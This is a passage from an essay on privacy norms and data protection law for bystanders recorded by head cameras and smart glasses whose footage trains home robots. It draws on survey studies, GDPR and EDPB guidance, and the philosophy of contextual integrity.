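| The purpose is training future AI models | −0.38 | 42.28 |
| Nobody tells the user about the collection | −4.15 | 38.13 |
| Nobody anonymises the conversations | −1.36 | 36.77 |
| Identifying details stay in | −2.03 | 34.74 |

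The effects of recipient and purpose are too small to distinguish from zero, while the last three are statistically significant. All of them are modest next to the baseline, which is already below the midpoint of 50. On average, participants disapproved even of the most carefully protected version. (The template said only that someone had asked the user for consent, and some participants may have imagined refusing.)

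### Bystanders in homes with smart devices

The survey closest to the father's position is about people recorded by someone else's smart-home device. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 761 people in the United States. Each participant imagined being either the owner of a smart camera, speaker or door lock, or a bystander in the owner's home. The owner and bystander were housemates, an Airbnb host and guest, a friend and an overnight visitor, or an employer and a domestic worker. Together, participants gave 33,674 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how acceptable it would be for various recipients to get the bystander's data for various purposes.

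Recipient and purpose mattered most. Frik and colleagues report the effects as changes in the odds of a more favourable rating. If half of participants would accept an information flow, the odds of acceptance are one to one. Lowering those odds by 50% makes them one to two, so a third would accept it. Lowering them by 77% means about 19% would.

| Recipient, compared with the device's owner | Change in odds | Purpose, compared with the safety of people in the home | Change in odds |
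|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's employees | −59% | Investigating a crime | +77% |
| A government body | −59% | Troubleshooting or improving the device | −50% |
| Another company's employees | −77% | Enforcing house rules | −68% |
| The owner's friends, family or neighbours | −82% | Sharing a memory | −75% |
| | | Recommending products or services | −79% |
| | | Monitoring work | −82% |

Participants on average found it unacceptable for anyone but the device's owner to receive a bystander's data, with a few exceptions for safety and criminal investigations. The plumber's upload is most like sending the data to another company to improve a product. If half of participants accept a flow, applying both reductions would leave about 10% accepting it. That estimate is probably too low, because the effects don't simply combine. Many participants who objected to companies in general made an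 exception when the company was troubleshooting a device, and those playing the role of bystanders accepted sharing data with the manufacturer's employees to fix or improve the device.

When participants judged this exception, they had in mind the camera or speaker already in the house, not a different company using the data to build a robot and sell it to other people. A robot developer could appeal to the exception because training is a way of improving a product, but that would stretch it beyond what participants were considering.

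Developers also face a problem with how long they keep footage. At the end of the survey, 67% of participants in the bystander role and 77% in the owner role said it was acceptable to keep bystanders' data until it had served its purpose and then delete it. Only 5% in the bystander role and 10% in the owner role accepted keeping it indefinitely. Once a company has published a training dataset and others have downloaded it, the result is close to indefinite retention, even if the company later deletes its own copy.

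Telling bystanders about the device had no significant effect on the ratings, even when the owner explained in detail what happened to the data. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* found a similar result for a robot that passed information to a human coach.

In that 2025 study, explanations did not make the sharing seem more appropriate, but letting people allow or refuse it did. When Frik and colleagues asked an open question about what controls bystanders should have, 21% of participants mentioned disclosure, 17% a way to opt out and 6% permission in advance, while 9% said bystanders needed no controls. Participants answered without being prompted with options, so many more than 6% might want a say if offered one.

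None of the four situations matches the plumber's visit. The only one that involves a worker reverses the roles, because the householder owns the camera and the worker is the bystander. In one of the models, the odds that participants would accept a data flow were 166% higher in that situation than among housemates, perhaps because they thought an employer was entitled to monitor the work. The plumber has no comparable claim to monitor his client's father.

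Some domestic workers also object to employers sharing footage of them. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a UK study, one participant said that "sharing footage with others goes way beyond what I'm comfortable with". Some other participants would let an employer show their faces to family members for harmless reasons, such as entertainment. People presumably expect discretion from household workers as well as from their employers, though no survey has compared the two.

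### Wearers and bystanders of camera glasses

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied camera glasses, which are much closer to the plumber's device. They surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 wearers in mainland China about six scenes: filming travel companions in the street, strangers in a shopping mall, colleagues in a meeting room, strangers in a hospital, friends at a private party and strangers in a gym. The "wearers" included people who might buy the glasses, and fewer than a quarter of the 232 had ever used a pair.

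On a seven-point scale, bystanders' concern about their privacy averaged 5.07, while wearers' concern about affecting bystanders averaged 4.59. Bystanders were most concerned in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26). The two groups differed significantly at the party (by 0.79 points), in the mall (0.72), in the street (0.51) and in the gym (0.42), but not in the hospital or the meeting room.

Wearers on average rated recording as reasonable in every scene, but their ratings fell from 5.92 in the street to 4.17 in the gym, barely above the scale's midpoint of 4. They too rated recording as least reasonable in the medical and fitness settings. The groups broadly agree about where recording is least reasonable, even though they disagree about how reasonable it is, which is some evidence of a shared norm that varies with context.

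Wang and colleagues also asked bystanders what information and protection they would want, and wearers what they would be willing to provide. With all scenes taken together, the two groups differed significantly on two of the ten items, control over data sharing and prior consent. The gaps were widest in the gym, where bystanders' ratings exceeded wearers' by 1.04 points for control over data sharing, 0.98 for knowing what the recording contained, 0.81 for prior consent, 0.71 for advance notification and 0.58 for knowing the recording's purpose.

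The paper's abstract overstates the gap when it says that bystanders "consistently" demand more than wearers will provide. Eight of the ten items showed no significant overall gap, and neither did a separate analysis that averaged the information items and the protection items separately across all the scenes. But the two items that did show a gap, sharing and consent, matter most for training data, since the plumber contributes to a dataset by sharing footage that nobody else in the house agreed to.

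Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the small recording light on current glasses was sufficient. Around two-fifths of each group said it was too small and easy to miss. Many also said that it can't be seen in bright surroundings, that people who don't know the device won't understand it, or that it is easy to cover up. Sound alerts were the most popular addition among bystanders, with 71.7% in favor, and 58.6% of wearers also supported them. A light or sound can show that a camera is on, but not that the recording will later be used to train a robot.

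The two surveys seem to disagree about whether people with cameras view recording differently from the people they film. Frik and colleagues found no significant difference between the roles after accounting for the other details, though they note that several earlier studies did find one. The way participants were given their roles may partly explain the disagreement. Frik and colleagues assigned roles at random, whereas Wang and colleagues recruited wearers from groups of smart-glasses enthusiasts and bystanders from university mailing lists. The enthusiasts may have been more relaxed about recording before they put on a camera.

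The surveys also asked different questions, one about whether an information flow is acceptable and the other about how much participants would do for a stranger. But when Frik and colleagues asked more directly about the owner's power to share bystanders' data, 44% of participants in the owner role found it acceptable, compared with 25% in the bystander role. I read both surveys as showing some disagreement, but most of it seems to be about how much the person with the camera gets to decide.

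### When the purpose is training AI

There appears to be no survey of how bystanders judge head-camera footage used to train a robot. The surveys that mention training are mostly about people's own data.

Tran and colleagues' vignettes included "training future AI models" as one of eight purposes. It lowered the rating by 0.38 points compared with improving users' experience, with a margin of error from about 2.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Participants evidently did not single training out. But they hardly distinguished any of the purposes, including fighting terrorism and personalising advertisements, so the result may reflect how they approached the task more than their views on training.

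It also conflicts with *Who Cares?*, where purpose was one of the two strongest influences. The surveys' designs may explain part of the conflict. Frik and colleagues listed the purposes together under each question, which encourages people to compare them, while Tran and colleagues placed the purpose in a paragraph with six other changing details. Disclosure shows the opposite pattern. It had a clear effect in the ChatGPT survey, where it changed from one vignette to the next, and no effect in the smart-home survey, where it stayed fixed for each participant. People may respond most to details they can see changing. This can't fully explain the results, since the type of device also stayed fixed and did make a difference, but it is a reason not to treat the size of an effect as a direct measure of how much people care.

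People express more opposition in opinion polls. noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany and reported that only 7% wanted the company to use their personal data for AI training. The group opposes the practice and wanted evidence against Meta's claim that users could reasonably expect it. Many people also tolerate things they don't want, so the 7% figure may understate how many would accept the practice.

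*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked whether companies should be free to train on public data without explicit consent. Among 212 members of the public, 4% were in favour and 90% against. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 31% were in favour and 64% against. The question was about the consent of copyright holders, so it applies more to authors than to people in the background of a video. Participants were recruited through mailing lists, social media and similar channels. Still, if developers are this much more comfortable than the public with training without consent, they should not rely on their own sense of what is normal to judge what the public accepts.

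TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports the poll closest to robot training, though it is also the least scientific. The site asked its WhatsApp followers about a $20,000 home robot "learning skills based on your in-home data". Of 870 voters, 409 chose an answer that expressed doubts about the learning but enthusiasm for a housekeeping robot, and 340 chose one that called it awful and a breach of privacy. Another 73 said they had always dreamed of such a robot, and 48 said they were happy for it to learn in their homes. The voters were self-selected, and they were imagining a robot they had bought themselves.

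More careful studies of household robots have the same limitation. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), 66% of participants would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with it taking clear images of private information. Most also disliked the idea of a robot storing such images while it worked. In *It’s like a pet… but my pet doesn’t collect data about me* (2026), 36 people from 15 American households designed a robot they could live with. They did not trust manufacturers to respect their data, and suggested, among other things, keeping it on the device and letting people see only the recordings relevant to them. But a household that owns a robot gets some help with the chores in return for being recorded, while the plumber's client gets only the repair she has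 already paid for.

Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise a recent survey by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi about what AI systems infer. The 598 participants saw vignettes in which AI-generated information about a person went to advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. The information described the person's present state, near future or more distant future. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on information about the present than about the distant future, particularly when it concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of information about the present.

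If that holds for robots, people would object more to a robot that predicts the father's dementia than to one that identifies his current illness. But the researchers gave every use in the vignettes a public-interest purpose, because they found it hard to assign a clear purpose to AI outputs. Ratings for an ordinary commercial use could well be lower.

### How far to trust the answers

A common objection to privacy surveys is that people don't act on their answers. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Contextual integrity partly explains this gap. Telling a chatbot about a rash and passing the conversation to an insurer are different information flows, and a person can welcome the first and object to the second. The objection is also hard to test for bystanders,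 who have seldom made a choice that researchers could compare with their answers.

The objection applies more strongly to predictions of behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that 65–90% of bystanders, depending on the scene, would do something defensive if they noticed someone recording with camera glasses. Avoiding the camera was the most common response, at 52–80%, and 26–51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. Confronting someone is harder than imagining it, so the figures for asking the wearer to stop in particular may be too high.

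It is also unclear whether vignettes measure norms or preferences. Frik and colleagues acknowledge that addressing participants as "you" may lead them to report their own preferences. They add that norms belong to groups, so a survey of individuals gives an incomplete view of them, though it can show an implicit consensus if most people answer alike.

An average rating near the middle of the scale doesn't show whether people agree on a norm, because it could come from general indifference or from two opposing camps. In the ChatGPT survey, the mean appropriateness rating was 37.6 with a standard deviation of 31.3, which is very wide on a 100-point scale. The details of the vignettes moved ratings by only a few points, so they can't explain most of that spread. A survey of 500 people by Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo, presented at the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, also found substantial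 differences between individuals across 96 scenarios involving language models. When people disagree this much, there may be no settled norm to violate.

The samples are narrow too. The participants in *Who Cares?* all lived in the United States, and more than 80% of those in *Mind the Gap* had a university degree. Culture probably matters, at least for attitudes to AI. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), people in China, Europe and the United States rated ordinary traffic cameras similarly. Europeans and Americans gave lower ratings to cameras with AI analysis, but the difference was smaller among Chinese participants. All three groups rated cameras lower still when the system publicly shamed offenders. Companies gather first-person recordings in many countries, so the average survey response in one country can't set the norm for the others.

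Surveys also ask people about a technology they don't understand. *Is it always watching?* (2025) interviewed people about social robots for the home, and none of the participants raised risks specific to AI, such as memorisation. People who don't know that a model can retain its training data might approve of training too readily, while those who imagine employees watching the video might object to a form of training in which nobody does. Wang and colleagues gave their participants an introduction to camera glasses and found that bystanders were about equally concerned regardless of how familiar they were with the glasses. Ignorance of the device therefore doesn't explain those results, though ignorance of what happens to the recording afterwards might.

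Acceptance can also reflect resignation. Some participants in the social-robot interviews disliked the data collection but saw it as inevitable. Such resignation may not raise approval in surveys, however. Shore Ingber and Andalibi found, to their surprise, that the more resigned their participants were, the less appropriate they judged flows of AI-generated information.

Finally, vignettes present trade-offs poorly. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) gives this as the main reason for not using them to study how many innocent travellers a screening system may flag. For robot training, the surveys are therefore useful mainly for the first stage of Nissenbaum's test, which is to determine whether a practice departs from existing norms. They provide little evidence of whether people would think the departure worthwhile if it led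 to a robot that could look after their parents.

### The norm for the plumber's footage

The plumber's upload very probably departs from what people expect. It sends an outside company an identifiable recording from inside a home, for the company's own commercial purposes and with no deletion date, and nobody asked the household. Each of those features drew disapproval in at least one survey, and no survey found general approval of anything similar. The surveys covered smart devices and camera glasses, but not recording by a visiting tradesman. If anything, the norm would probably be stronger in that case, since the client let the plumber in to do a particular job.

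Removing the father's face and the label would help, but perhaps not enough. In the ChatGPT survey, anonymising the data and removing identifying details together raised the predicted rating by about 3.4 points, but still left it below the midpoint. That survey concerned participants' own conversations, and people may care much less about a clip that shows only a pair of hands and a pipe. There is no good evidence that such a clip breaches any norm once it leaves the house.

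The surveys do not establish a norm for training on recordings, as distinct from uploading them. Either there is no existing norm for training to breach, or there is one that nobody has measured.

A vignette survey could answer this without much difficulty. It could describe a plumber with a head camera and vary what the camera records (the pipe, the medicine, the father or the argument), who receives the footage, whether the household agreed, and whether the purpose is to settle a dispute over the bill or to train a repair robot. In some versions, the training could happen on the plumber's phone without uploading any footage, to separate objections to training from objections to the upload. Participants could say what they would want and what they think most people would accept. Frik and colleagues paid their participants between $3.25 and $4 each, so participant payments for a survey of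 the same size would total about $3,000. Any company that can afford thousands of hours of footage could afford that.

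## What notice, consent and data protection law settle for bystanders

A survey of what people expect from a plumber would be cheap, but a developer might object that it is unnecessary because the company could ask the people in each recording for consent and use only the footage of those who agree. If consent is enough to make an information flow acceptable, premise 2 is irrelevant.

This reply is hard to fault when everyone concerned has really agreed. If the client, her father and the relatives arguing in the next room all watched the recording and told the plumber he could sell it, few people would think he had betrayed them. But the reply works here because of a norm. Tradesmen are expected to be discreet for the household's benefit, so the household can waive that discretion. People can't waive every norm this way. Some electoral laws forbid voters to show anyone a marked ballot, because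 otherwise someone could bribe or bully them into showing it. Consent is one transmission principle among many, and the norms of a context determine when it is necessary and when it is enough.

Getting valid consent is also difficult. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", as Korff quotes it in a reply to a consultation. For a head camera, this means that people must know what will happen to the recording and be able to refuse without being penalised. The request must also come from someone accountable for how the footage is used, and go to the person whose information it is.

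### The wearer

Even the people wearing the cameras may not be told what the recordings are for. HubEgo-100K's wearers signed an agreement, and the hypothetical plumber earns a fee, but NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a very different arrangement at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Three men handed out cameras and smart glasses on the factory floor. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there, said it was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera. She said "nobody told me anything about it," and learned only when NPR interviewed her that the footage was meant to train robots to take over her job.

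Kirubakaran knew that she was wearing a camera, but not why. NPR does not report what happens to workers who refuse, but refusing would have been risky for her because she earns $90 a month, has worked at the factory for ten years and says it is the only job she knows how to do. (Whether acceptance under such pressure can support a norm is a separate, philosophical problem.) A developer who buys such footage from a data company may never have any contact with the worker.

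Other workers sign up because they are paid by the hour for the data. NPR had the impression that many are in Kirubakaran's position, but it gives no count. So a developer can't assume that wearers have consented just because they put the camera on themselves.

### The bystander

Bystanders are often unaware that anyone is recording them. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports a study by HateAid, a German campaign group, in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's camera glasses as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Probably fewer than 39% of passers-by understand the light, since they have to notice it first. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) adds that a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable the light. Meta has reportedly updated the glasses so that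 the camera stops working if someone tampers with the light.

A phone strapped to a plumber's head is much easier to spot than camera glasses, so data collectors could do better than the makers of glasses at alerting bystanders to recording. But bystanders can't tell what the video is for just by seeing a phone or a recording light.

Better notice would also leave many people dissatisfied, because a brighter recording light would warn them without keeping them out of the recording. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, reports a representative survey in which 82% thought it important to mark recordings clearly and 76% did not want others to record them with smart glasses. If the same people answered both questions, at least 58% gave both answers.

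It is also hard for bystanders to refuse. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, told Soares that bystanders would have to walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete the footage. If bystanders do nothing and the footage is later used to train a model, they are unlikely to find out. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, said it is currently very difficult to prove that a company used someone's data for training.

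European regulators hold that consent obtained after the recording "would not be valid", according to the passage that SmarterArticles quotes. So the plumber can't film first and ask the household to sign a consent form afterwards. He is also poorly placed to ask, because he earns money if the household says yes and probably doesn't know who will eventually download the file.

Consent is much more practical in homes than on the street. A repair usually begins with an appointment, so the data company could write to the household beforehand, name the recipients, explain the training and ensure that the repair costs the same whether or not they agree to be recorded. It could tell the plumber to stop recording if a visitor arrives, and remove anyone who had not agreed from the footage. Many bystanders want a say before they are recorded, and this would give them one. The company would lose some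 footage, and households that agree may differ from those that refuse, but neither problem seems serious enough to justify not asking.

Another option is to film where there are no bystanders. Objectways, a company in Karur that sells first-person recordings to AI developers, has fitted out a floor of its building as a three-bedroom house, where NPR watched a woman film herself chopping onions. But these sets lack some of the variety that developers want. Objectways also pays Americans to record their own housework, partly because many Indian households eat from steel plates, and a robot trained to grip those might break a ceramic one.

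### The owner of the place

Perhaps the owner of a place could decide for everyone in it. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* that the Dutch data protection authority has urged cafés and festivals to ban camera glasses in their house rules. Several music venues had already done so after staff or visitors caught a man filming women near the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam.

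An owner's refusal to allow recording protects everyone on the premises, including people who never notice the camera. But an owner who allows recording has not obtained the agreement of the people being recorded, such as a café's customers or a factory's workers. A sign on the door helps café customers, who can go elsewhere if they don't want to be recorded, but it helps hospital patients far less because they can't easily leave. *Smart glasses*, a page from the French data protection authority CNIL, lists medical offices, changing rooms and toilets as places where people expect a high degree of privacy.

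The same is true in the kitchen. The client can protect her father by keeping the camera out of the house, and she can agree to a recording of her sink. But the medicine is his, so she can't agree to share information about it on his behalf unless he has asked her to manage such things for him.

### What Meta's terms allow

Meta's glasses are consumer products, not tools for collecting robot data, but the company's terms show how an agreement with wearers can affect everyone else. The terms depend on how the wearer uses the glasses. According to an FAQ hosted by the retailer Sunglass Hut, Meta does not train AI on photos and videos in the wearer's gallery. Meta also lets wearers choose whether to share "Additional Data" on how they use the device, but according to its help page, that choice does not cover photos and videos.

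Meta AI, the built-in assistant, has a feature that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. According to an earlier Meta FAQ quoted in Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues*, Meta stored all photos processed this way and used them to train its AI, with help from human reviewers. Contractors may still review images that wearers share with Meta AI. Meta says it filters them first, for example by blurring, but eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that reviewers have seen people using the toilet.

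Under a separate policy for sound, the *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta stores voice recordings and transcripts by default and uses them to train its speech technology. Wearers in the European Union can opt out of storage, but those in the United States no longer can, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. A bystander whose voice is in the background has no setting to change in either place.

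Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) defends a distinction between these uses by arguing that bystanders may want to know when someone takes a photo, because the wearer might share it, whereas a wearer who asks the glasses to translate a menu only wants help. This fairly describes what the wearer intends, but the risk from training is nearly the reverse, because the saved photo stays out of the training data, while the picture of the menu, and of anyone sitting behind it, may go in.

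US Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta about the glasses on 28 October 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* that they asked what imagery the company uses for AI training, what safeguards it has against capturing intimate images without consent, whether it had assessed the risk of voyeurism, and whether people can have their data deleted. As of early December, Meta does not appear to have published an answer.

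The senators' argument in the letter is very close to contextual integrity. They accept that a person might knowingly request a service that involves human review, but they object to showing the same intimate moments to strangers to train AI. They also note that most bystanders have not consented. A wearer's agreement with Meta can't supply that consent, because it covers only the wearer.

### What European law requires

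European law doesn't rely on that agreement alone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out its preliminary position on 13 October 2026. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) says the GDPR applies when glasses capture, store, adapt or otherwise process information about an identifiable person.

"Processing" under the GDPR is broader than an information flow. Training a model on the plumber's own phone might pass no information about the father to the company, but it would still process the father's data. The objection that nobody reads a model's weights is therefore a poor defence when the training clips show identifiable people.

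Data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, such as sharing a video only with a friend or using the glasses for translation in private. The board wants regulators to interpret this exemption narrowly. The exemption does not cover posting a video publicly on social media or professional use, so the plumber could not rely on it. Hamburg's data protection authority appears to be stricter. Krempl (2026), in *Smart Glasses and the GDPR*, reports its view that people lose the exemption if they film uninvolved third parties with the glasses or allow Meta's AI training.

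Most duties under the GDPR fall on the *controller*, whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. The data company would almost certainly be a controller of the plumber's recording, since it decides what to collect and why, and the plumber might be a joint controller. A company that makes smart glasses or runs their AI can also be a controller, for example when it analyses an image containing other people to answer a wearer's question. It has to comply with the GDPR even if the household exemption covers the wearer, and it should not rely on the wearer to inform bystanders. By the same reasoning, a data company could not meet its own duty to inform people just by requiring the plumber by contract to warn his clients.

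When a controller reuses a recording for a new purpose, the EDPB requires that purpose to be compatible with the original one. A repair firm that films jobs to settle disputes, and later decides to train a robot on the footage, would have to show that the two purposes are compatible. This rule does not help much against a company that collected the footage for training in the first place, because that company has no new purpose. The company still needs a legal basis for the training, however.

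Where consent is impractical, the usual candidate is *legitimate interests*. An opinion by the EDPB (2024) on AI models sets out a test with three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real instead of speculative.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest.
3. The interests or rights of the people in the data must not override it.

A plan to build a robot that mends leaks might pass the first step more easily than a plan to build a general-purpose model with no chosen use yet. At the second step, the company would struggle to argue that the father's face is necessary if it could remove the face without making the robot worse at plumbing.

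The third step is difficult for bystander footage in general. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the board's view that legitimate interests would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. One of the board's reasons, in the passage quoted by SmarterArticles, is that bystanders would not expect such training, especially when they don't know they are being recorded. The statement doesn't bind companies, but it strongly indicates how regulators are likely to approach a complaint.

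The board's reasoning also weakens the case for replacing norms with consent. If a company can't get consent, it has to rely on a legal test that depends partly on what people expect, and surveys such as the one by Frik and colleagues provide evidence of those expectations. But expectations are an imperfect substitute for norms, because if companies trained on bystander footage for long enough, people might come to expect it without finding it appropriate.

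### Proposed changes and the Dutch case

The law may become more favourable to developers. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on changes to the GDPR that are not yet law. According to Soares, the Council would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. It would also drop the European Commission's proposed unconditional right to object to the processing. Objectors would instead have to use the GDPR's existing Article 21, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection.

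Sardeli argues that the Council's version would leave people with less control, because they would have to justify their objections while companies carried on using the data. But an unconditional right to object would help the father little unless someone told him about the recording. The change to the legal basis may matter more to bystanders, but its effect is uncertain. The EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that developing an AI model can be a legitimate interest, so explicit recognition would change little unless it led regulators to treat the other two steps as a formality instead of requiring companies to pass them in each case.

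A court in Amsterdam may rule sooner on whether Meta can train on footage of bystanders. The Dutch consumers' association and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, have brought summary proceedings against Meta. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) describes the foundations' argument that the glasses breach Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent. The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril* lists five demands, the best known of which is a ban on sales. The groups also want the court to stop Meta from training AI on images and voices of people in the Netherlands recorded with the glasses, and to make existing glasses record only with the explicit permission of the people in view, or of their parents for children.

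At the hearing on 26 November, Meta argued that it had not designed the glasses for secret filming and that a ban was a matter for politicians or the regulator. Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026) also reports the company's arguments that people can misuse any product, that other companies sell similar glasses, and that a ban would hurt the great majority of users, who bought the glasses for legitimate reasons. These are reasonable points against a sales ban, but they are much weaker against the demand about training, because Meta does the training itself, whether or not any wearer misuses the glasses. The ruling, due by 24 December 2026, would apply to Meta's glasses and not to a plumber's head camera, but a decision on the training demand could still influence how other courts treat bystander footage.

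### Lawful and appropriate are different standards

An information flow can be lawful and still breach a norm. Suppose a dinner guest wearing camera glasses films the medicine on the counter and sends the clip to one friend for a laugh. According to the EDPB, sharing a video with a friend can fall under the household exemption, and then the GDPR does not apply. Other laws might, but even if none did, the guest would have betrayed the family's trust. The Council's proposal could create similar cases in AI training. If a company's interest in building robots prevailed over the father's objection, the company could lawfully train on his image even though the plumber had passed on what he saw in someone's home.

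The law can also be stricter than the prevailing norm. A tourist films a busy square with camera glasses and publicly posts the clip, which shows a dozen strangers in the background. People have posted holiday pictures like this for years, and most of those strangers would probably not mind. But public posting takes the tourist outside the household exemption, and the Dutch authority warned in September 2026 that sharing images from the glasses is not allowed unless everyone in them has given permission. The law is perhaps stricter here because a regulator can't tell in advance which stranger is hiding from a violent former partner. A developer can't tell either, so following only the norm would leave that person unprotected.

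## Whether prevailing norms have moral authority over what agents learn

According to Premise 3, departing from a setting's flow norms is wrong unless someone can justify it. The tourist's clip is a reason to doubt this. If the norm about holiday pictures does not protect a person in hiding, it is fair to ask why anyone should defer to it. It is also fair to ask why a robot developer, who has never been in the client's kitchen, should defer to what people expect there.

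### Why expectations might bind anyone

Part of the answer is that the compromises behind old norms, on which Nissenbaum bases her presumption, reflect experience of what a context needs. Nissenbaum's essay *Privacy in Context* (2007), which shares its title with her later book, gives the example of voting. Citizens vote in secret, which gives a chief executive and a mail clerk an equal voice. Members of parliament vote openly so that the public can hold them to account, although this exposes them to some of the pressure that secrecy spares citizens. Both rules would be hard to derive from a general definition of privacy. People presumably arrived at them by finding out what elections and parliaments need.

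The norm that plumbers don't talk about what they see in a home probably reflects experience of the same sort, since households can't hide every trace of their lives before each repair. But the norm dates from a time when the worst an indiscreet plumber could do was gossip. People know the harm gossip does, and a permanent recording in the hands of strangers is presumably worse. Nobody has yet learned from experience how useful a plumbing robot would be. So the norm is decent evidence about the harm of uploading the recording but almost no evidence about the benefits.

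People also plan around norms. Nissenbaum's 2010 book, as quoted by Internet2, describes a right to live in a world where our expectations about personal information are "for the most part, met". The client left her father's medicine on the counter because she had no reason to hide it. Had she known that tradesmen sell video of their visits, she could have put it in a drawer. Uploading the video takes advantage of a choice she made under the old norm, which wrongs her even if that norm was not especially wise.

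Some philosophers look for a more basic reason to follow norms than reliance. In *The moral force of socially constructed norms*, Valentini argues that when we are obligated to follow a social norm, it is because we have a duty to respect people's "permissible and authentic exercises of agency". Klosko, in *Obligations and respect for social norms*, discusses the case of Abel, who takes off his shoes because the custom is central to other people's sense of themselves. Klosko also quotes Valentini's conditions, which are that the commitments behind the norm must be authentic and morally permissible, and that respecting them must not be too burdensome.

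Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts both that there is a duty to honour other people's convictions and that the conditions on it are informative. But the plumber can owe the family discretion even if nobody has a general duty to respect customs, because he came into the house on an understanding.

A developer that pays a plumber for footage of his clients' homes is paying him to break their trust. The clients trusted the plumber and had no understanding with the developer, but that doesn't excuse the developer. One that buys the dataset two sales later is further removed, but it can still see from the footage that somebody let a tradesman in, and it can ask the seller what the household knew.

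### When the norm itself is bad

A practice isn't right just because people accept it. Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, criticises Nissenbaum's normative arguments on roughly this ground. According to Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Rule objects to inferring how social life ought to be from how it is, and thinks that appeals to a context's values are closer to "friendly persuasion" than to right answers. Prégent illustrates the problem with American healthcare. Nissenbaum gives its purposes as curing illness and relieving suffering, but someone observing how the system runs could argue that its dominant values are commercial. Home repair is open to the same dispute. Its purpose might be cheap repairs or repairs that leave people secure in their homes, and the camera is easier to justify if the purpose is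 cheap repairs.

This objection overstates Premise 3. Under that premise, departures from prevailing norms need a justification, but a practice that conforms to them may still be unacceptable. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) accepts that some expectations may not deserve to be met and wants a theory of privacy to explain which ones do.

Prégent points out, however, that a practice normally reaches the moral stage of Nissenbaum's test only after an evaluator has flagged it as a departure from prevailing norms, so a bad practice that fits a bad norm may never reach that stage. Prégent also recounts Austin's 2003 worry that contextual integrity can't explain why public surveillance is wrong once a society is used to it. The obvious fix is to put conforming practices through the moral stage too, at least when they involve homes or hospitals. Nothing in the theory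 forbids this, though it would make the theory more work to apply.

Unequal power within a group makes the problem worse. McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, argue that a group's most privileged members often set its norms, and that a designer who relies on those norms can miss everyone else's concerns. The vulnerable people they discuss include immigrants, people living in poverty and survivors of domestic abuse. In the American smart-home survey, participants were more willing to accept data flows about a domestic worker than about a housemate. A robot developer who treated that result as authoritative would record domestic workers more freely than housemates, even though the workers are less able to object.

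Norms that restrict information can be unjust too. The expectation that family matters stay in the family protects a violent husband as well as a sick father. If the plumber sees a bruised and frightened child, he should tell someone, even if the household expects him to keep quiet.

One response is to add a moral minimum that no local norm can override. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a proposal of this kind by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin. It draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people fare by what they are able to do and be. Under the proposal, an information flow is unjust if it pushes anyone below a minimum in any of ten core capabilities, which include bodily health, emotions and affiliation with others. A gain in one capability can't make up for a loss in another. The researchers'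 example is a flow in an American workplace that supports employees' health but weakens their affiliation with others.

The minimum would protect the domestic worker and free the plumber from having to keep quiet about the child. It also concedes something to the critics, because its authority comes from human dignity and would hold even if nobody had ever expected it. Roemmich and colleagues argue that adding it is still faithful to the theory's roots, because Walzer's later writings accept minimum moral standards.

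The opposite complaint is that norms block improvements. Nissenbaum grants that many welcome changes broke old norms, some of which had survived only because earlier technology allowed nothing better. Her test can approve such changes at its second stage, but the presumption in favor of existing norms still delays them, and people who would benefit from a robot go without one while the developer gathers its justification.

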